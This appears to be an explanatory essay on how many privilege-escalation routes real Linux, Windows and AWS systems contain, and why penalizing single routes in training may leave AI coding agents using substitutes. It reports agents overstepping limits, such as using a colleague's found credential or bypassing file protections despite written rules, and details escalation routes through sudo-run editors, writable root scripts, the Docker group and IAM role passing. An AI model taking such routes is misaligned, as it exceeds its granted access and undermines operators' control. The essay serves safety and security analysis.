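# How Many Routes to Higher Privileges Real Computer Systems Offer, and What That Means for Penalizing AI Agents

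## Privileges, penalties and the question of substitutes

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions on a computer system that one was not meant to have. Security engineers have long studied how intruders do it. It now concerns AI developers too, because agents built on language models work inside real systems under their own accounts and sometimes gain more access than their instructions allow. Developers can train an agent not to do this by lowering its score whenever it does. But a system often has several routes to the same access, and penalizing one leaves the others usable. The penalty's effect then depends on how many other routes there are and whether the agent turns to them.

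### A failing build

A privilege is a permission to do something on a computer system, such as read a file, change a setting or act as an administrator. A principal is whatever holds privileges, such as a person's account, a service account under which a program runs, or a role in a cloud platform. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls the principal the unit of accountability because the records point to a principal when something goes wrong. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that lets its holder act as a principal. The system can check the secret but not whether the right party is holding it.

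Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program and tests it. The agent runs under its own service account. It traces the fault to a file in a protected directory, which it can read but not change. It could report that it needs write access and let someone else decide. Or it could get the access in a way nobody intended, such as through a careless setting, a tool that runs with higher privileges than the agent, or a password left in a log. Each of these is a route, a sequence of steps that leads from the agent's starting privileges to a given higher privilege.

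MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* (2014), an entry in a catalog of attack patterns, describes an adversary who performs an action "that they are not supposed to be authorized to perform". This definition depends on what people meant to allow, which may well be less than what the machine allows. If the agent uses a colleague's password, every check on the server passes and no software breaks, but the agent has still escalated its privileges because nobody gave it the colleague's authority. The agent doesn't have to be an adversary in any ordinary sense. In the example, it is only trying to produce a working build.

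The obstacle is usually deliberate. It reflects the principle of *least privilege*, and the glossary entry of that name from NIST, the US standards agency, says that a system should restrict users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum that their tasks require. A coding agent is such a process, but somebody has to guess the minimum before anyone knows where the fault lies, so honest work runs into refusals. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that under a strict security policy, 675 of 2,051 trials with coding agents had at least one blocked action. Most of these involved outgoing network connections, but 283 trials had a refusal over privileges and 158 a refusal over files, the kinds in the running example. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access control system for agents, treats refusals as a normal part of operation, and one of the system's settings has the agent ask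 the user for the missing permission. An agent can therefore report the problem, provided that someone has set up a way to receive the report.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) is the closest experimental match to the example. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play the user and the computer from there, steering the session toward a chosen situation. In one situation, the agent has to edit a file and finds it read-only. In another, the system rejects the agent's credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Three recent models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 across all situations on a 1-to-10 scale of how far the agent overstepped its task. About seven sessions in ten scored the minimum, so overreach was the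 exception, but a small cluster scored well above the rest.

### Penalizing a route and closing it

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more probable and the choices in low-scoring attempts less so. For the coding agent the reward might be 1 if the build passes and 0 if it fails. That reward is the same whether the agent had the access or took it, so if a borrowed password gets the build to pass, training makes borrowed passwords more common. To counter this, developers can draw up a penalty list, the set of routes or step types for which training lowers the reward. (A step type is a kind of action, such as using a found credential, that may occur in many routes.) The new reward is

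R′(a) = R(a) − λ · L(a)

where a is one attempt, R(a) is the original score, λ is the size of the penalty, and L(a) is 1 if the attempt uses anything on the list and 0 if it does not. For an attempt that takes an unlisted route, L(a) is 0 and the reward is what it always was. The same holds for a listed route that the scoring procedure fails to notice.

An administrator can close a route by correcting the careless setting or cancelling the leaked password, which stops it from working for the agent and everyone else. A penalty changes only how likely the agent is to take the route, which remains available when the agent meets a situation unlike those in its training.

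Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a similar pair of measures: a page of written rules for coding agents, and a gate, a simple filter that blocks forbidden requests and logs them. In one test situation, an approved service refused the agent's request while an older one, marked "do not use", was also available. Behind the gate, the three agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps. The same agent made all five attempts, and the gate stopped every one. With no gate and only a neutral file in place of the rules, the agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. For most of the boundaries, an error in the run script kept Dhuri from measuring whether the rules changed what agents did, so the study is better evidence about gates than about rules.

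Lim and Neo provide some evidence on that missing half. When they added an explicit written prohibition on bypassing file protections, two of their three models stopped doing so entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, continued. A written rule is not a training penalty, but both act on the agent and leave the system unchanged, and the result of either depends on the agent.

The gate stops only the requests its designer thought to block. Whether developers close a route or penalize it, there may be a substitute, meaning another route to the same privilege that still works and carries no penalty.

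### The nearest unblocked strategy

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, makes the best-known argument that agents will move to substitutes. Suppose a decision procedure ranks option X highest. Its designers dislike X and add a penalty P that they think covers everything objectionable about it. The top-ranked option may then be X′, the one most similar to X that does not trigger P.

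Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it can conceive of more options, and it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedules, and it starts researching an unlisted one. After further patches, it plans to have machines administer the heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Some of the patches appear to work. After the last one, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well until its options widen again. Good behavior after a penalty is therefore weak evidence about what a more capable version of the same agent will do.

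None of this requires malice. An earlier wording of the article, on the forum LessWrong, states that the agent has no hidden preference for the forbidden thing. The designers have ruled out the highest-ranked option, and the next one happens to be similar. In the running example, a penalty on using the colleague's password might leave an administrator's token in some other file as the next best way to repair the build, because the token also gives the write access that made the password useful.

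Yudkowsky attaches three preconditions. One is that the agent selects actions by their consequences, or that some other search favors X′ for the same reasons it favored X. Training alone can arguably supply such a search. An agent that never compares alternatives will still come to favor unlisted routes if it happens to find them during training and they score well.

Another is that the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of X. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, if a player's goals count against playing in the center, the designers can search the whole game to check that no other square serves the same strategic purpose as the center while falling outside their definition of it. Alignment Forum's *rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, if we cannot search it for all the best strategies and its known mechanics do not let us easily rule outcomes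 out. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* observes that even chess becomes rich once people play it in a room, where a player can bribe the opponent or switch the pieces.

The remaining precondition is that the designers have no complete specification of what they want. Chess as an abstract game does not meet it. The game is far too large to search exhaustively, but a programmer can specify exactly which final positions are wins, and so never has to patch the definition of good play. For the coding agent, the rule "use only the access that somebody meant you to have" is short in English, but a scoring procedure that uses only a server's records cannot apply it, because the records show which permissions exist and not which of them anybody intended.

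One hope is that an agent penalized for specific actions will still learn the general rule. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, is patched not to break white vases, and then breaks a blue one. After enough patches, it might infer that it should leave all vases alone. One commenter added that neural networks tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones, and that "no vases" is simpler than "no white vases". Another replied that this helps only when the rule we want is also the simpler one. For computer access, it is hard to say which rule is simplest. The agent could learn "stay within the access you were given", but it could also learn "leave passwords in logs alone" or "avoid whatever the scoring procedure detects".

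Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky underneath the article. He accepted the argument but doubted that it would matter much, because he thought a design that used an ad hoc penalty to "maximize X, but rule out some bad solutions" "looks totally doomed" and people were unlikely to build one. He saw the problem as ad hoc proxies for human values in general, of which "do X but not Y" is only one kind. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed over whether advanced agents would maximize anything over a rich space of options. Christiano favored approval-directed agents, which choose the actions that an overseer would rate most highly, and Yudkowsky bet that those would end up maximizing too. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* concedes part of this and prefers approval-directed systems that do not use their ingenuity to exploit their users, but does not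 treat the worry as fatal.

The reply is less reassuring for a coding agent than it may have been for Yudkowsky's imagined one. A reward for passing builds, minus a penalty for listed routes, closely matches the form that Christiano expected people to avoid. One point in its favor is that a trained agent need not maximize its reward in every situation. It has habits that scored well in training, and those may be broader or narrower than the penalty list. Neither writer thought that a list of prohibitions could make a highly capable maximizer safe, but their exchange does not settle how well one works on the agents that companies train today.

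Yudkowsky recommended letting AIs act only within categories of strategy that people have positively approved. Computer security has followed a similar principle since the 1960s, refusing access by default and allowing only what someone has explicitly permitted. The build server in the example already works this way, and the agent cannot write to the directory because nobody put it on the list of those who can. Routes to higher privileges still exist because permissions that each made sense when granted can add up to access that nobody approved.

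### Three questions about one server

Of the three preconditions, richness is partly an empirical question, at least for computers. The Alignment Forum's definition includes a spectrum from tic-tac-toe on paper to the internet and the real world, and a build server falls somewhere between. It has a finite number of accounts, files and permissions, and software can trace many of the connections between them. It also runs a great deal of code, some of it with undiscovered flaws, so no count of its routes to higher privileges is certain to be complete. One can still count the known routes, and the counting is easier to think about if the question "will a penalty push the agent to a substitute?" is split into three.

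If developers penalize the use of the colleague's password, the system alone determines whether there is another working way to write to the directory. On a small, well-kept server there may be none, and then an agent that avoids the password can only report the problem or fail.

The discovery probability is the chance that an agent finds a given route in one attempt at a task. It depends on the agent, how much time it has and how much of the system it can see. Even if this probability is low, an agent may well find the route during training, because training involves so many attempts. If the probability is one in a thousand and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one discovery in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. Training can reinforce even a single discovery if it scores well.

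Whether a substitute is worth using depends on the reward, which the developers partly control. Suppose a repaired build earns 1 and a failed attempt earns nothing. If an honest report also earns nothing, even a substitute that works one time in twenty earns more on average than reporting. If a report earns 0.6, a substitute that works half the time is the worse choice, because it earns 0.5 on average.

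A server may contain dozens of routes to higher privileges that a given agent never finds, and an agent may find a route and not use it. In the experiment with the rejected credential, Lim and Neo had placed the substitute within easy reach, so the models were likely to find it. The models used it in 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions.

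## Why one operating system can contain many routes

On a Linux machine, one file holds every user's password in scrambled form, and only the administrator may change it. Users need to change their own passwords without the administrator's help, so Linux comes with a small program that anyone can start and that runs with the administrator's privileges. It should check who is asking, change that person's record and stop. But its privileges would let it change every record in the file and nearly everything else on the machine, so if the check contains a mistake, whoever started the program may get some of that power.

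Most routes on a single machine begin with ordinary work that users with few privileges can do only by triggering a program with more, usually more than the work requires. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Techniques to Obviate Setuid-to-Root Binaries*, trace much of this excess to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, devices and the network. For many operations, the kernel checks only whether the request comes from root, Linux's administrator account. Administrators often want a different rule, such as "any user may attach this USB drive in this place". The kernel cannot express that rule, so a program with root's privileges has to apply it.

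In the classic case, described in University of Texas lecture slides, a compiler had permission to update a system billing file, where it recorded how much computing time each user had used. It also let users choose a file for debugging output. When a user chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The access check passed because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the user did not. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains that the compiler "serves two masters", the user and the system, and cannot separate the authority it gets from each. Hardy had tried writing more detailed rules about which files a program could open, but new permissions made secure programs insecure and new restrictions broke legitimate ones. The last version of the rule needed fourteen logical operators.

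### Programs that run with their owner's privileges

A program normally runs with the privileges of whoever starts it. If its file has a mark called the setuid bit, it runs with the privileges of the file's owner instead, and the owner is often root. The programs that change passwords and attach drives work this way. Jain and colleagues found 82 software packages containing setuid-to-root programs in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux. The package that attaches drives was on 99.99% of the more than 2.5 million systems in their data. About nine in ten systems had no setuid-to-root programs other than the 28 most common.

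Most of these programs come with the operating system, so an administrator may never have chosen them. One reason to keep them is that developers can patch a small program faster than they can change the kernel. Distributions have removed the ones they could do without, and Ubuntu had dropped roughly 30 packages' worth since 2008. Linux also divides root's power into parts called capabilities, so a program can hold some without the rest. In practice, these capabilities were too coarse. More than 38% of the kernel's capability checks required the same very broad one, and changing a password required six capabilities.

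Jain and colleagues built a prototype that moves the checks in setuid programs into the kernel, so that the programs need no special privileges. They examined 40 past exploits of these programs and found that none would have given the attacker new privileges on the prototype. Compiling the kernel took less than 2% longer. However, the prototype deals only with this class of route, and they explicitly excluded flaws in the kernel and in background services that run as root.

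An administrator can also switch the mechanism off. According to Ubuntu's manual page for a kernel setting named "no new privileges", a process with the setting on cannot gain privileges by starting a program. Nobody can turn the setting off for that process, and every process it starts inherits it. This suits a coding agent because an administrator can apply the setting to the agent alone. It does not stop a process that already has high privileges from acting on the agent's request or on a file the agent has changed.

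### Delegated administrator rights

Administrators often want to delegate one task without giving away their other privileges, such as letting a support team restart a web server or a build account install packages. On Linux they usually do this with sudo, which reads a list of who may run which programs as which user. Unlike most setuid programs, a sudo rule is a deliberate grant, but the person who writes it may know only what the permitted program is usually used for.

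Sudo is a setuid program on most distributions, so the two classes overlap. Airbus CERT's *Analyzing the unsafe chroot behavior of sudo CVE-2025-32463* examines a sudo flaw that researchers published in June 2025 and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that September. A machine can therefore have a route through sudo even if all its sudo rules are sensible.

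The closest thing to a full remedy is to delegate a narrow program that does one job and accepts no other instructions. A weaker remedy is to monitor what the delegated program does. The Sudo project's *Sudo 1.9.8: intercepting commands* (2021) describes a feature that checks the commands a permitted program starts. It gives an example rule that forbids three named shells, the programs through which people type commands to the system. The rule covers only the shells its writer thought of, which is the same weakness Yudkowsky described in penalties.

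Replacing sudo closes only some of the routes to root. openSUSE's *File README of Package enable-no_new_privs* describes a package that stops every setuid program from working and replaces sudo with a tool called run0. Run0 has a system service start programs, so it needs no setuid bit. This removes the flaws peculiar to setuid programs, but if an administrator lets someone run a text editor as root through run0, that person can still use it to change system files.

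### Why a text editor matters

A text editor opens and saves files, and many editors can also start other programs, such as a spelling checker. An archiver reads the files it packs and writes the files it unpacks. These are all intended features. When an ordinary user runs the editor, it can open only the files that user can already open. With root's privileges, the same editor can open everyone's password records or save changes to a system script. An administrator who lets a colleague run the editor as root to maintain one settings file may have given that colleague control of the whole machine.

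GTFOBins is a public catalog of such tools, which it describes as useful for getting past local restrictions "in misconfigured systems". For each tool, the catalog's data file lists functions, such as reading or writing a file, starting a shell, or loading outside code. It also lists the contexts in which each function works: with no special privileges, through sudo, with the setuid bit, or with certain capabilities. Some tools are listed only because they open another one. For instance, a program that shows its help text in a separate viewer gets whatever functions the viewer has.

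The catalog has several hundred entries. The 52 entries from 7z, an archiver, to busctl, a tool for inspecting system messages, include three that are second names for other tools. Of the other 49, the catalog lists 47 with at least one function that works through sudo, but only 30 with one that works with the setuid bit. Some programs give up the extra privileges when they start under setuid, so a tool that offers a route through sudo may be harmless with the setuid bit.

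The size of the catalog is not the number of routes on a machine, because no machine has all of these tools installed, and an installed tool gives a user nothing new until someone grants it privileges that the user lacks. A server with one of the tools and one bad sudo rule therefore has more routes of this kind than a server with 200 of the tools and no careless grants. The catalog also leaves out kernel flaws and leaked passwords, which need no special tool.

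The GTFOBins catalog is probably also incomplete. *LOLBins Against the Machine* (Abutbul, 2026), a report from the security company Pentera, describes a program that traces whether a tool's user can control which other programs the tool starts, and uses a language model to judge the traces. Abutbul ran it overnight on the roughly one thousand programs in the main program directory of a fresh Ubuntu installation, and it flagged some that GTFOBins did not list. Abutbul presents these as candidates for further investigation, so they don't establish how many programs the catalog is missing.

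### Scheduled jobs and services

Much of the work on a server happens with nobody logged in. Backups run at night, weekly jobs delete old logs, and web servers and databases start whenever the machine does. Administrators often run these jobs as root because a backup has to read everyone's files and they don't want jobs to fail overnight. Each job relies on files, such as a script, a settings file or a shared piece of code. If a less privileged account can change one of these files, its user can control what the job does as root.

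For instance, a developer may have asked for write access to a script to fix it, and an administrator may later have scheduled the script to run as root. In *ChainReactor*, De Pasquale, Grishchenko and colleagues (2024) describe a practice machine on which a web server's account could edit a backup script that root ran regularly. Their software collects facts about a machine, such as who can write to which files, and searches for a sequence of steps from an ordinary account to root. It also found previously unknown routes on 20 cloud machines. They advise anyone who wants other routes to delete from the facts a program that the first route needs, which forces the search to look for another.

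An administrator can close this kind of route by letting only root change the files that root's jobs rely on and the folders that contain them. The administrator can also give each job its own account with only the access it needs, so that taking over the job gives less access. The first fix takes little effort but is easy to undo by accident, since anyone who later loosens a folder's permissions may not know which jobs depend on it.

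### Stored credentials

A program that runs unattended cannot prompt anyone for a password, so someone has to leave the credential where the program can get it. That may be a settings file or the data the system passes to the program at startup, which other programs on the machine can sometimes read. Credentials also end up unintentionally in places such as logs, old backups and the history of typed commands. The colleague's credential in Lim and Neo's experiment was in a file of this general kind.

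A kernel interface sometimes returns secret data along with harmless data. Jain and colleagues found a utility that needed only to identify the physical disk underneath an encrypted one. The kernel interface it used also returned the encryption key, so the utility had to run as root. They switched it to another source that provides only the disk's name.

Deleting a leaked password from a log does not close the route, because copies may remain and the password still works. The administrator has to cancel it and issue a new one. Using credentials that expire within minutes or hours limits the damage, as does storing credentials in a separate service that releases each one only to the program that needs it. But the program has to prove its identity to that service, and whoever controls the program can do the same and get the credential.

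### Membership of powerful groups

Linux lets administrators put accounts into groups and give permissions to the group. Some groups grant far more power than their names suggest. Members of the group that can read raw disks can read every file on them, regardless of the files' permissions. A more common example on build servers is the group that controls Docker, which runs software in containers, partly isolated environments that share a kernel.

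According to *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021), Docker's background service needs root privileges and containers run as root by default. Members of the `docker` group can use that service to start a container with access to the host machine's files, so membership is close to having root. Administrators grant it because developers need containers all day and would otherwise have to ask for each one.

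Removing accounts from the group closes the route, but the developers then need another way to run containers. One option is "rootless" containers, which work without a privileged service. They depend on a kernel feature that lets ordinary users create their own isolated environments, and that feature exposes more of the kernel's code to those users.

### Flaws in the kernel

Some routes come from unintended mistakes in the kernel. The kernel handles requests from every account and has full control of the machine, so a mistake in handling one request can let an ordinary user become root even if every setting is correct. Administrators decide only how soon to install fixes and how much of the kernel each account can reach.

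Such flaws can last for years. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes GhostLock, which a security company found with an AI tool. In the company's demonstration, an ordinary account became root in about five seconds, and the attempt succeeded 97% of the time. Finding one flaw also doesn't rule out others nearby. SC Media's *‘Bad Epoll’ vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android* (2026) describes a flaw that the AI model Mythos missed, although it had found a related one in the same section of code. The researcher Jaeyoung Chung then found the missed flaw by hand.

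The same goes for fixing one. In *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, Mascellino (2026) reports that six Linux flaws became public in October 2026, and that a working exploit for one of them was public before the kernel's developers had merged a fix. That flaw lay in a code path that the fix for earlier flaws had missed. A support company used the exploit to become root on recent versions of four Linux distributions. For a while, even a server with every released update installed could have had this route. A suggested stopgap was to restrict the kernel feature that rootless containers depend on. An administrator who had adopted those containers to avoid the Docker group would have had to choose between the two protections.

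Kernel flaws can also combine with other classes. LWN's *A security bug in AEAD sockets* covers a flaw, present since 2017, that lets an ordinary user alter the kernel's temporary copies of files. The public demonstration used it to corrupt a setuid program. In *SUID needs to go*, a reader, chris_se (2026), pointed out that the setuid program was only the easiest target and that changing the system's account records would also have worked, so a machine without setuid programs would still have been vulnerable.

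### How Windows compares

Windows has no setuid bit, so an ordinary user who needs something privileged done typically asks a service, a background program that often runs under the powerful SYSTEM account. Services are exposed to the same mistakes as Linux's scheduled jobs. If an ordinary user can replace a service's program file or change its settings, that user can choose what runs as SYSTEM.

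Each Windows process also carries an access token, which records its user, its groups and a set of named privileges. Some of these privileges resemble Linux capabilities, and some are similarly broad. The backup privilege lets its holder read files regardless of their permissions, because backup software needs to. The impersonation privilege lets a service act as the user who contacted it, so that it applies that user's permissions instead of its own. This is a sensible way to address Hardy's problem of two masters. But many service accounts hold the privilege by default, and an intruder who controls such a service may be able to act as a more powerful account that connects to it. The remedies are similar to those on Linux: separate accounts for services, fewer privileges in each token, and tight permissions on service files. Windows also has its own catalog of legitimate tools that intruders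 can misuse, LOLBAS, which ENNA's *GTFOBins vs LOLBAS* calls the equivalent of GTFOBins.

### Three ways into the protected directory

In the running example, the coding agent can read the faulty file on the build server but cannot change it. Suppose the server has a fairly ordinary history. Last year an administrator let the build account run an archiver as root because some packages had to go into system folders. A weekly cleanup job runs as root from a script in a folder that the build account can edit. The account also belongs to the Docker group because half of the company's builds run in containers.

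Any of these would let the agent change the file. It can run the archiver, which it is permitted to do, and unpack a corrected copy into the protected directory. It can edit the text of the cleanup script so that the script makes the correction the next time root runs it. It can also start a container and open the directory from inside, with root's privileges. These actions have little in common, and none of them uses the colleague's password, so a penalty for using found credentials would not apply to any of them.

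Each route would also need a different fix. The administrator would have to replace the archiver rule with something narrower, move the cleanup script, and find the developers another way to run containers. Until then, the build account's normal work requires it to unpack archives as root, edit scripts in the cleanup script's folder, and start containers. If the agent's developers penalized those actions regardless of purpose, they would be penalizing the agent for doing its job. The penalty would have to depend on what the archive, script or container was for.

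## Routes through cloud permissions, build tools and leaked credentials

Suppose the company in the running example moves its builds to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform that rents out computers, storage and ready-made services. The company's AWS account is a space with its own principals, programs and data, not a single login. The faulty file is now in protected storage there, and the coding agent can again read it but not change it. On the old server, the kernel decided what each user could do, largely from the permissions on files. In AWS, a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM) checks every request, such as one to read a file, start a machine or create another principal. Many routes to higher privileges in a cloud account rely on what IAM's own rules allow, so they work even if no software has a flaw.

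### How one principal comes to act as another

An IAM user is a principal with lasting credentials, usually a person or a program. As on Linux, users can belong to groups with their own permissions. A role is a principal with no lasting credentials. Another principal *assumes* the role and receives temporary credentials with the role's permissions. Policies are documents that list which operations a principal may perform and on which resources, and each role also has a policy that lists who may assume it.

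With roles, administrators don't have to store a credential for each program, because AWS supplies fresh ones, but whoever controls a program still has its role's permissions. People who set up programs also need to choose a role for each one, which AWS calls passing a role. Someone who is allowed to create programs and pass them any role in the account can give an administrator's role to a program they control. Linux's setuid programs also run with more power than the people who start them, but those people can't choose what the programs do.

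*SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) lists five layers of rules that together determine what an AWS principal may do: policies on the principal, policies on the resource, limits for the whole organization, a ceiling on the principal's permissions, and limits on a single session. An administrator who reads only one layer can easily misjudge what the principal can do. Roles can also assume other roles, so a principal may reach a permission through a chain that no single policy describes.

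Some routes require the combined permissions of two principals. For example, the agent and the colleague might each lack the permissions to change the protected file, but an agent with both credentials could change it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that tools that examine one principal at a time miss such routes.

### Five ways to gain a permission

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAC*, manually checked the documentation of more than 14,000 AWS operations to see whether each could pass permissions from one principal to another. They sorted the permission-passing operations into five categories.

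| Category | How a principal gains permissions | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | It asks IAM to grant them, for example to itself | 15 |
| Permission delegation | It has another service or program request them, for example by updating a deployment that sets a program's role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | It links itself to a principal that already has them, for example by joining a group | 6 |
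| Code execution | It runs code as another principal, for example by replacing a program's code | 42 |
| Credential takeover | It creates or resets another principal's credential | 7 |

The last column counts *permission flow templates*, of which there are 219. Each template consists of the type of principal that permissions flow from, the type they flow to, and all the operations that can start that flow. For example, the template for groups and users includes the operation that adds a user to a group.

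Delegation accounts for 149 of the templates. In these, something with its own authority changes permissions on someone else's behalf, much as Hardy's compiler used its own authority to write to the billing file for a user. The request, inheritance and takeover categories, which an administrator would probably check first, together account for only 28.

### Spreading permissions until nothing changes

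Hu and colleagues use the templates to draw a graph of an account, with an arrow wherever permissions could flow from one principal to another. Some flows are already on, such as the flow from a role to a program that runs under it. Others are off, but a principal with the right permission could switch them on. If A(y) is the set of permissions that principal y holds, each round of the calculation replaces it with

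A′(y) = A(y) ∪ A(x₁) ∪ A(x₂) ∪ …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are all the principals with a flow to y that is on. The rounds continue until one of them adds nothing. This result is called a fixed point.

In the running example, the three principals are the agent's service, the build role it runs under, and a release role that publishes finished programs. The release role can write to the protected storage. The build role can assume the release role because the company publishes after every successful build.

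| Stage | Agent's service | Build role | Release role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | assume release role | write |
| After round 1 | assume release role | assume release role | write |
| After round 2 | no change | no change | no change |
| Agent assumes the release role, then round 3 | assume release role, write | assume release role | write |
| After round 4 | no change | no change | no change |

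After round 2, the agent's service can't yet write to the storage, so a tool that stopped there would report no problem. But the service now holds a permission that can switch on another flow. If it uses that permission, it gains the write permission in the next round. The calculation always ends because the sets only grow and their size is limited. Three principals and two permissions make six possible holdings, and two exist at the start, so at most four can be added. Hu and colleagues modeled their own example on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, in which an intruder went from one role to another and took data on more than 100 million customers.

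The fixed point shows whether the agent can get the permission, but not in how many ways. Suppose the build role may also edit its own policy, because a setup script once needed that. The agent could then give the build role the write permission without using the release role. The answer for the agent is still "yes", so it doesn't reveal the second route. To find that route, one can delete the permission to assume the release role and run the calculation again. If the agent still ends up with write permission, another route exists. De Pasquale and colleagues' advice for finding other routes on a Linux machine works in the same way.

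Hu and colleagues' program detected privilege escalation in all 533 configurations they tested, each of which had at least one known case. On the 500 configurations that they generated with a language model, three existing tools missed 12%, 20% and 26%. All three tools also failed on the two configurations from real companies, which had routes of five or more steps. The generated configurations draw on published attack techniques that the templates also cover, so the program's perfect score on them is fairly weak evidence. Its success on the real configurations is better evidence, but there were only two of them.

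Another version of the program starts without most of the configuration and queries the customer about whether particular principals hold particular permissions. With at most 100 queries, about 1% of those possible, it detected 73% of the cases in the generated set. A version that used random queries detected fewer than 7%. An agent that can see only part of an account is in a similar position, and may not need to see much more if it can identify which permissions tend to matter.

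### The published catalog

In 2018, the security researcher Spencer Gietzen published 21 permissions and combinations of permissions that allow privilege escalation in AWS. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), another researcher, Seth Art, expanded the list to 31 in 2021, mostly by reading the source code of a tool that searches for such routes. In December 2025, he launched Pathfinding.cloud, a public catalog with 65 entries.

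Detection tools have not kept up with the catalog. In 2021, the four open-source tools that Art tested each found between 14 and 22 of the 31 routes. By December 2025, the open-source tools in Art's evaluation together missed 27 entries, or 42% of the catalog. A company could run all of those tools, fix everything they reported and still have some of these routes.

AI has since sped up the search. *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (Art, 2026) describes using language models to look for new routes and automated tests to check each one, because the models also propose routes that do not work. The workflow found over a dozen new routes. Other researchers keep finding routes too. Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust published several through a single AWS service, Bedrock AgentCore, on which companies run AI agents, according to *Autonomous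 offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* (Art, 2026).

Some of the growth from 21 to 65 published routes comes from new AWS services and some from researchers documenting routes that had existed for years, so it doesn't mean that a typical account has three times as many routes as in 2018. But a penalty list based on the routes published in 2018 or 2021 would have left out most of the routes known today.

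### Near variants

The AWS service CloudFormation sets up cloud resources from a written description. A set of resources made this way is called a stack, and a stack set creates the same stack in several accounts or regions. One of the documented routes to higher privileges is to create a stack and pass it a powerful role, so that CloudFormation acts with that role's permissions. A stack set can serve the same purpose through different operations. Datadog Security Labs notes that nobody had documented this second route, although it is very similar to the first.

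This closely matches Yudkowsky's X and X′. A penalty for creating a stack with a powerful role would not apply to an agent that created a stack set instead. Both routes involve passing a role, so a penalty for passing powerful roles would cover both. But some legitimate deployments need powerful roles, so the broader penalty would have the same problem as one on unpacking archives or starting containers.

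Other variants differ only in the permissions the principal needs. Lambda is AWS's service for running small programs, called functions, without managing a server. Someone with permission to replace a function's code can use the function's role once something runs the function. Someone who also has permission to run the function doesn't have to wait. The catalog gives these two cases separate identifiers so that toolmakers can check for each. Combining them would shorten the catalog, but it would still describe the same accounts.

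### What one account contains

Suppose the coding agent is allowed to replace the code of any function in the company's account. If the account has no functions, the permission is useless. If the functions have no roles, the agent can run its own code but gets no new AWS permissions. If they have roles but none can write to the protected storage, the agent may gain other access, but not direct write access to that storage. And if the agent can't run functions and nothing else runs them, the new code never runs.

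Every catalog entry has prerequisites like these, and many also depend on a service that a given company may not use, so most of the 65 are probably absent from any one account. Only measurements of real accounts can show how many remain. Those that remain can still matter, and eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* describes an intruder who failed to assume administrator roles and then gained administrator access through a function.

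A single catalog entry can also stand for several routes. If five functions have roles that can write to the protected storage, the entry for replacing a function's code gives the agent five routes to that permission. A single route can also use two entries, if the agent first has to assume a role that is allowed to replace the code. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) describes a collection of practice environments for researchers, which began with one environment per catalog entry. The collection now has more than 100 because it also covers routes with several hops, routes from a development account into a production account, and other kinds of misconfiguration.

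The 219 templates, the 65 catalog entries and the 100 practice environments therefore count different things, and none of them is the number of routes in an account. A template describes a kind of flow between two types of principal, while a catalog entry describes a set of permissions that someone has shown to be enough to gain higher privileges, so the difference between the first two figures does not mean that the catalog is missing 154 routes.

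### Routes between serverless applications

Cloud customers can install ready-made applications from a provider's public repository. Many consist of functions, and their developers decide which permissions each function gets. *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, presented by Liu, Yang and colleagues in February 2026, examined what someone who controls one such function could reach. They analyzed 308 AWS applications that had their own access rules and more than ten deployments each. Their tool flagged 26 of these, and the developers confirmed the problem in ten, seven of which came from AWS itself. On Alibaba Cloud, the tool flagged two of 55 applications, and both were confirmed. Five of the problems received entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

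In one AWS application, a framework for managing deployments, six functions shared a role that could assume any role in the customer's account, including an administrator's. A function in another AWS application, a portal for developers, could create new functions and pass them any existing role, which is dangerous only if the account has a powerful role to pass. In an account with both applications, the portal's function could create a function with the framework's role and use it to assume the administrator's role. This route exists only when a customer installs both applications, so reviewing either one alone would not reveal it.

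Routes can also cross between accounts. AWS lets functions in different accounts share packages of code called layers, which load automatically when a function starts. Whoever controls a layer can run code with the permissions of any function that uses it. Liu and colleagues counted seven main ways to share resources between AWS accounts. Two of them, layers and container images, can run code automatically.

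Liu and colleagues argue that removing unneeded permissions, the first step in most cloud security advice, is not enough, because the permissions that two applications each need can still combine into a route to higher privileges. Their other recommendations include limiting each permission to named resources and not sharing powerful roles between functions. Their study assumes an attacker who has already taken over a function. That may take an attacker some effort, but a coding agent whose job is to maintain a function starts with that control.

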